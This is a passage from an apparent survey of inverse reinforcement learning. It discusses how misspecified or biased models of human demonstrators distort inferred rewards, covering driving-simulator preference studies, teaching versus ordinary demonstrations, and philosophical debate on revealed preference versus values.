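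Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence itself when the discount factor or the expected effects of actions are wrong. These limits are proportional to the size of the mistake but can be very loose. For this driver and an assumed discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 720, while the actual divergence is 0.39.

The main result requires that only one reward fits best and that c is above zero (strong log-concavity). The second condition can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

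Hong and colleagues also show that when actions are continuous, an expert who differs only minutely from the assumed model can still produce a squared error more than half the largest possible. The expert they construct departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions recorded, so they reasonably consider the case unlikely.

Experiments support the view that small errors in the model of the expert lead to small errors in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, an agent chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more dangerous trip to a goal worth 3. The agent either discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated the chance of slipping, and the error in the goal's inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. In another experiment, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before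 moving far enough sideways. The researchers first modelled them as almost perfect players, then mixed in a copy of their actual behaviour. The more of the copy they mixed in, the more accurate the inferred position of the pad became.

In each of these tests, the unknown part of the reward was a single number. The slow-lane failure could not occur because it requires a huge bonus and a huge penalty that nearly cancel.

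### Why the two sets of results are compatible

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that fit | Often many | Only one fits best |
| Cases covered | The worst | The average over recordings |
| Measure of error | How differently two rewards rank policies | Squared difference between parameters |

The first row matters most. If a reward can include both the bonus and the charge in the slow-lane example, many combinations of the two make the recordings equally probable, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' formula gives no limit on the error. If the observer knows every reward except the value of avoiding the hard stop, a small mistake about the expert's patience causes only a small error in that value.

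The two measures of error can also give opposite results. Penalties of 1 for jerk and 0.5 for delay differ from penalties of 2 and 1 by a squared difference of 1.25, but they rank all policies identically, so Skalse and Abate's distance is 0. Penalties of 0.01 and 0.005 differ from −0.01 and −0.005 by a squared difference of only 0.0005, but they rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance is 1. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure for this reason. Hong and colleagues chose it because the reward may later be used in an unknown environment, and they acknowledge that better measures exist.

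A researcher who uses a short, well-supported list of features can reasonably hope that a slightly wrong model of the expert's behaviour will have little effect on the inferred reward, and can check by refitting with several discount factors. There is much less reason to hope for this when the reward is a neural network that scores every transition separately.

### Biases that reveal preferences

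A biased expert's reward can be easier to infer than a perfect expert's. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated experts with many kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer the reward.

In one simulation, a driver who had to merge was given one of four rewards with different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless their reward put a lot of weight on speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

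| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four equally likely rewards, an observer who had not watched the driver would give each a probability of 25 per cent. The percentages are geometric means calculated from Chan and colleagues' scores. Watching the far-sighted driver revealed nothing about the reward, because the driver made the same sensible manoeuvre under all four. In small random environments, all but one of the biases could also make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, at some strength and with enough data.

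The benefit depends on knowing the expert's bias. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the result could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to consider a distant one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward was almost as large as the distant one or larger.

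The model of the expert's bias doesn't have to be exact. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. But all the experts were simulated, and each had a single bias, while real people combine several.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations, because this could reveal more about their rewards. That might help a robot, but it would be a poor way to study someone's ordinary priorities, since the researcher would have to assume that the training changed only how far ahead the person looked.

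### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows which biases an expert has, a neural network could learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests this idea by having a network learn the expert's planner instead of relying on a formula for it. This sometimes gave better rewards than a wrong assumption about the bias. But the network could only approximate planning, and replacing an exact planner with it lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

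A better network would remove that practical obstacle but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the network would still have to learn the planner from something other than the behaviour it is used to explain. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method relied on one of two assumptions: that the planner is close to noisily rational, or that the network can first learn the planner from examples with known rewards. Such examples are hard to get for people. A researcher could pay drivers for smooth driving and see how they respond, but would then have to assume that they plan the same way when nobody is paying them.

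### Several imperfect experts

Another approach limits how far an expert's mistakes can leave the expert short of the best possible performance, without describing the mistakes themselves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the researcher sets this limit for each expert, and the method discards any reward under which an expert falls further short than that. Each additional expert can then narrow the set of remaining rewards but never widen it.

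The paper proves that this can work even if no expert is nearly perfect, as long as the experts' mistakes differ in the right ways. In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, each expert knew only one. The researchers measured how far the best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one expert and 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy fit, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the fit treated mistakes that most experts shared as preferences.

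In a second test, five experts each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. The researchers trained a language model to score answers using the experts' demonstrations, then checked how often it scored a correct answer above an answer with at most one error. It did so 64 per cent of the time with one expert and 75 per cent with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

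The paper calls the method model-free because it doesn't assume a formula for how the experts choose. But the stated limits are still assumptions about behaviour. Suppose an observer with a discount factor of 0.95 treats the impatience of the driver who holds speed as a mistake:

| Largest shortfall the observer allows | Highest possible value of avoiding the hard stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 1.4 | 12.0 |
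| 3 | 13.7 |

A limit below 1.4 excludes the true value of 12. A higher limit includes it and every lower value down to zero, so the observer learns less about how much the driver minds hard stops. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on other data.

Like the assumption of a perfect expert, the limits allow a reward that is the same everywhere. The method avoids this reward by looking for the one that puts the experts furthest ahead of some other policy, which the researcher assumes is much worse. This is another normative assumption, and often a reasonable one. Most drivers get closer to what they want than they would by steering at random, even if they brake too late.

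## Why behaviour can differ from what the expert values

Suppose a reward uses the right features, is inferred from a complete record and predicts a driver's behaviour well. An engineer might build a car that drives by that reward and expect the driver to enjoy riding in it. Researchers can test this by having people ride in a car that drives the way they do.

### Fifteen drivers as passengers

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, ran this test in a driving simulator with 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. They returned later as passengers and rode through some of the same tasks in four automated styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs, and disguised it by changing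 the scenery and the order of the tasks and smoothing out some of the wobble in the steering. The passengers rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Basu and colleagues gave each driving style a defensiveness score, based on features such as the distance to the car ahead, the speed in a turn and how early the driver braked. The styles people preferred were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.0121). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

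The students were also poor judges of how they drove. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent failed to recognise their own style, although random guessing among the four styles would fail 75 per cent of the time. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their real style, but 0.86 with that of the style they preferred. The higher correlation may arise because people like a style that seems familiar, or because they assume a style they like is their own.

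The evidence for a more defensive preference is fairly weak. The sample is small and young, and the significance test treats about 60 preferences from 15 people as though they were independent. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when analysed separately, and in one of the others, people on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking. They could also choose from only four styles, so the study doesn't show exactly how they wanted the car to drive.

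Basu and colleagues compared passengers' preferences with the recorded driving and didn't run IRL on the recordings. But a reward that accurately reproduced the driving would also reproduce the ways the driving differed from what the passengers wanted.

A larger survey had a similar result. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. On a scale from 0 for cautious to 1 for aggressive, their own driving averaged 0.482 and the car they wanted averaged 0.381. Among people who said they trusted such cars, the difference wasn't significant.

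The respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly online, who described their own driving. If they misjudge their style as often as the students did, 0.482 measures how aggressively they think they drive. The two studies therefore disagree slightly, because the students wanted the style they believed was theirs, while the survey respondents wanted a calmer one. Distrust of the car might explain the difference, since the respondents had to imagine it and the students had at least ridden in a simulated one.

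### Habit, skill and pay

Several influences can separate what someone does from what they value, and they affect the inferred weights differently. The three-manoeuvre driver, with penalties of 1 for jerk and 0.5 for delay, makes the effects easy to calculate. This driver has the same values in every row:

| What else affects the driving | Shares of A, B, C | Inferred penalty for jerk | Inferred penalty for delay |
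|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38%, 23%, 38% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Habit: takes C without thinking half the time | 19%, 12%, 69% | 4.85 | 3.07 |
| Habit: takes A without thinking half the time | 69%, 12%, 19% | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| Skill: half of all attempts at C turn into B | 38%, 42%, 19% | −2.28 | −1.49 |
| Pay: loses money worth 1 for each unit of jerk | 69%, 6%, 25% | 2 | 0.5 |

Every row fits perfectly, so the fit gives no warning that anything is wrong.

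A habit of taking C looks like an intense dislike of both jerk and delay, while a habit of taking A looks like a mild liking for both. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite research that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning when time is short. So a habit may have begun as a good choice. Perhaps the driver settled on C when the slip road was shorter and never reconsidered after it was rebuilt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of choice that give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. For drivers, that might mean giving more weight to recordings from unfamiliar roads, where they have no habits.

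Limited skill can look like caution. In a pilot for the simulator study, one participant recognised their own driving because the car stopped too early at a junction. They had braked too soon, which they blamed on a tight pedal. Braking early raised the defensiveness score, so a driver struggling with the pedal could have seemed unusually careful. Basu and colleagues adjusted the brake and steering before the main study. If an inferred weight changes after an hour's practice or a change of pedal, it was probably measuring the driver's skill.

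Incentives are a simpler case, and in the table the fine adds exactly 1 to the penalty for jerk. As with the delivery driver whose employer docks pay for hard stops, the weights predict the driving correctly but overstate how much the expert values a smooth ride. The incentive can also be a threat. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government because staying out of it seems dangerous. That person would rather riot than not, but may not want a new government.

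Sometimes, however, other people's expectations are part of what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between following a norm because it is convenient and caring about the norm itself. One driver may let others merge to avoid being honked at, while another does it because it seems fair. Rewards inferred from their driving in ordinary traffic would put the same weight on courtesy for both, but the two might behave differently towards a learner who is too timid to honk.

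### Driving and being driven

A person's role, as driver or passenger, can change what they want, even if they drive skilfully, thoughtfully and without pay. Basu and colleagues connect their result with an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. Unlike the driver, a passenger often doesn't know the car is about to brake until it does.

In that case, the weights inferred from someone's driving can be correct for when they drive, but the weights on closeness or speed may be too low for when they ride as a passenger. More recordings of their driving won't help, because they contain no choices the person made as a passenger. The researcher could instead ask people to choose between rides and fit separate weights to those choices. Basu and colleagues likewise conclude that learning what people want from a car requires more than demonstrations.

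### Demonstrating in order to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who thinks about what an observer will infer:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | demonstration)^α

The observer in this formula assumes that the person is simply doing the task. The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most informative demonstrations, even if they are inefficient.

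To compare this model with real behaviour, the researchers had people cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points. Some participants just did the task. Others knew that another person would learn by watching them and then use that knowledge on a different grid. These teachers crossed a greater variety of safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the people who were just doing the task.

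Someone who read the detours as ordinary behaviour might infer that the teachers enjoyed orange tiles, when they only wanted to show that orange was safe. Ho and colleagues' IRL algorithm couldn't infer this, because they didn't allow positive weights on the colours. With that restriction, it recovered the true rewards better from teaching than from ordinary behaviour. Similarly, a driving instructor's conspicuously early braking may be misleading about how they drive alone but informative about how they want the pupil to drive.

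The researcher may not know whether someone was teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk on a pavement beside some grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses either surface equally often, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to grass being allowed or forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one in three if the robot assumes the person is just walking, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching.

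Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming someone is teaching can never give a better result, on average, than wrongly assuming they aren't. Call a robot literal if it assumes that people are just doing the task. The proof needs only two comparisons:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher is trying to help it.
2. With an ordinary person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because the literal robot's assumption is correct.

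They then tested both assumptions on the demonstrations from the coloured grid. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who had been asked to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that people varied. The teaching model described behaviour better than the ordinary model for only 70 per cent of those asked to teach.

This result is surprising because the teaching model was better overall at predicting what the teachers did. Milli and Dragan show how a better prediction can lead to a worse inference. In their example, people with one of two rewards give one of three demonstrations. Under both of the models they compare, the first demonstration comes only from people with the first reward and the third only from people with the second, so only the middle demonstration is ambiguous. One model predicts the third demonstration especially well, which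 makes the nine recorded demonstrations four times as probable as they are under the other model. But the other model handles the ambiguous demonstration better. It gives the nine correct rewards a joint probability of 14.8 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent. (The paper multiplies the 14.8 by an extra two-thirds, apparently by mistake, which would reverse the result.)

### Whether a choice reveals a preference

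Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much people's choices reveal about what they value. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics because nobody could observe it, and to work from choices alone. His work led to revealed preference theory, whose strongest version holds that a preference is only a pattern of choices. On that view, a student who drives aggressively but prefers to be driven defensively has one preference about driving and another about being a passenger, and the two are equally real.

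Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that people may choose by a social or moral code, so their choices needn't show which outcome they would prefer. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects revealed preference theory entirely. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of the options based on everything they consider relevant, and it leads to a choice only when combined with their beliefs.

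Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates the role of belief with someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi because they think it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that this person likes wasabi would make bad predictions. The simulator study suggests a similar case. If a car had a button marked "drive like me", many of the students might press it, since they preferred the style they believed was theirs. Their choice would show a preference for the ride they imagined, and some would get a more aggressive ride than they wanted.

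Beck's other main objection is that a preference defined as behaviour can't explain that behaviour. If preferring to slow down just means slowing down, the preference can't explain why a driver slowed. A weight on closeness can't explain it either if the weight only summarises the driver's record.

Defenders of choice-based accounts usually have limited purposes in mind. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic models are about choices, not the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) responds to the objection about explanation, arguing that a theory can explain choices by unifying them, without naming their causes.

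Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists must take beliefs into account, but only when describing the options. The person in Beck's example chose "what I believe is avocado", and the preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way. According to Beck, Thoma's proposal is that the description must include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present or absent.

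Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice because it matters to them, so deciding which features to include already requires knowledge of their motives. IRL researchers face this difficulty whenever they write a feature list. Beck's reply is persuasive for anyone who needs to know in advance which features will matter in a new situation, but it matters less to someone who only wants to summarise past choices.

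Someone drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, uses this example to argue that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be the desires people ordinarily talk about. Beck answers that a preference can be a mental state without being conscious. Beck also imagines an observer who sees the person only on days without a meeting. "Prefers coffee to tea" would summarise the recorded choices perfectly, but it is false as a claim about how the person decides and would wrongly predict coffee before the next important meeting.

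If preferences are only patterns of choice, an inferred reward can still predict what the expert will do in similar conditions, and a machine can use it to make similar choices. Those uses cover much of engineering, including the route recommendations in Google Maps. On Hausman's view, a researcher who also finds out what the expert believed can use the reward to help explain a choice and predict how it would change if someone corrected a false belief, for example by telling the students which style was really theirs. Without evidence about beliefs, his view doesn't justify calling the reward a preference. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* goes further and urges economists to consider models in which people don't always prefer what they choose.

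### Preferences and the values behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would capture their values poorly. A preference only ranks one option above another. People rank options for reasons that involve concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, and the ranking leaves those reasons out. Without them, it is hard to tell what someone would prefer when facing a new kind of choice.

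Inferring a reward also means assuming that people can always compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If they had to choose repeatedly and picked each country half the time, the noisy-choice model would assign the countries equal rewards. It would also predict that making one country better by a single unit of reward would raise its share of the choices to 73 per cent. But someone who can't compare the countries might still choose each half the time, and the model would then wrongly assign the improvement no value.

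A reward that depends only on the present situation also can't account for a broken promise or other broken commitment unless the description of the situation includes that commitment.

One reply is that researchers can treat each value as a feature and let the weights combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but object that it still assumes an exchange rate between any two values. They add that a concept like helpfulness involves working out another person's goals, not just measuring something observable. This second objection applies mainly to simple features, since the courtesy feature for lane changes already calculates another driver's costs, and more elaborate features are possible. The exchange-rate objection is harder to answer within a single reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate score for each value and leaving some options unranked.

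A defender of preferences can also reply, correctly, that Hausman's rankings are enough to predict choices among the options they cover, because the rankings already reflect every value that affects those choices. But two people may have the same ranking for different reasons, and they may disagree about a new option.

Others want to keep preferences and correct the distorted ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that deciding which preferences are distorted takes a judgement from outside the preferences. Deciding which influences on the three-manoeuvre driver to discount also takes an outside judgement. Most people would discount a stiff brake pedal, but they may disagree about a habit the driver has grown fond of, and the recordings can't resolve that disagreement.

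Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept inferred rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one aim against another, such as planning a journey, where people weigh time against comfort. An exchange rate of two units of delay for one of jerk is a result of this kind. They would object to applying it far outside ordinary driving or treating it as a general account of what the driver values. With an injured passenger, the same driver might brake and swerve to save time, or drive more gently than usual, depending on the injury.
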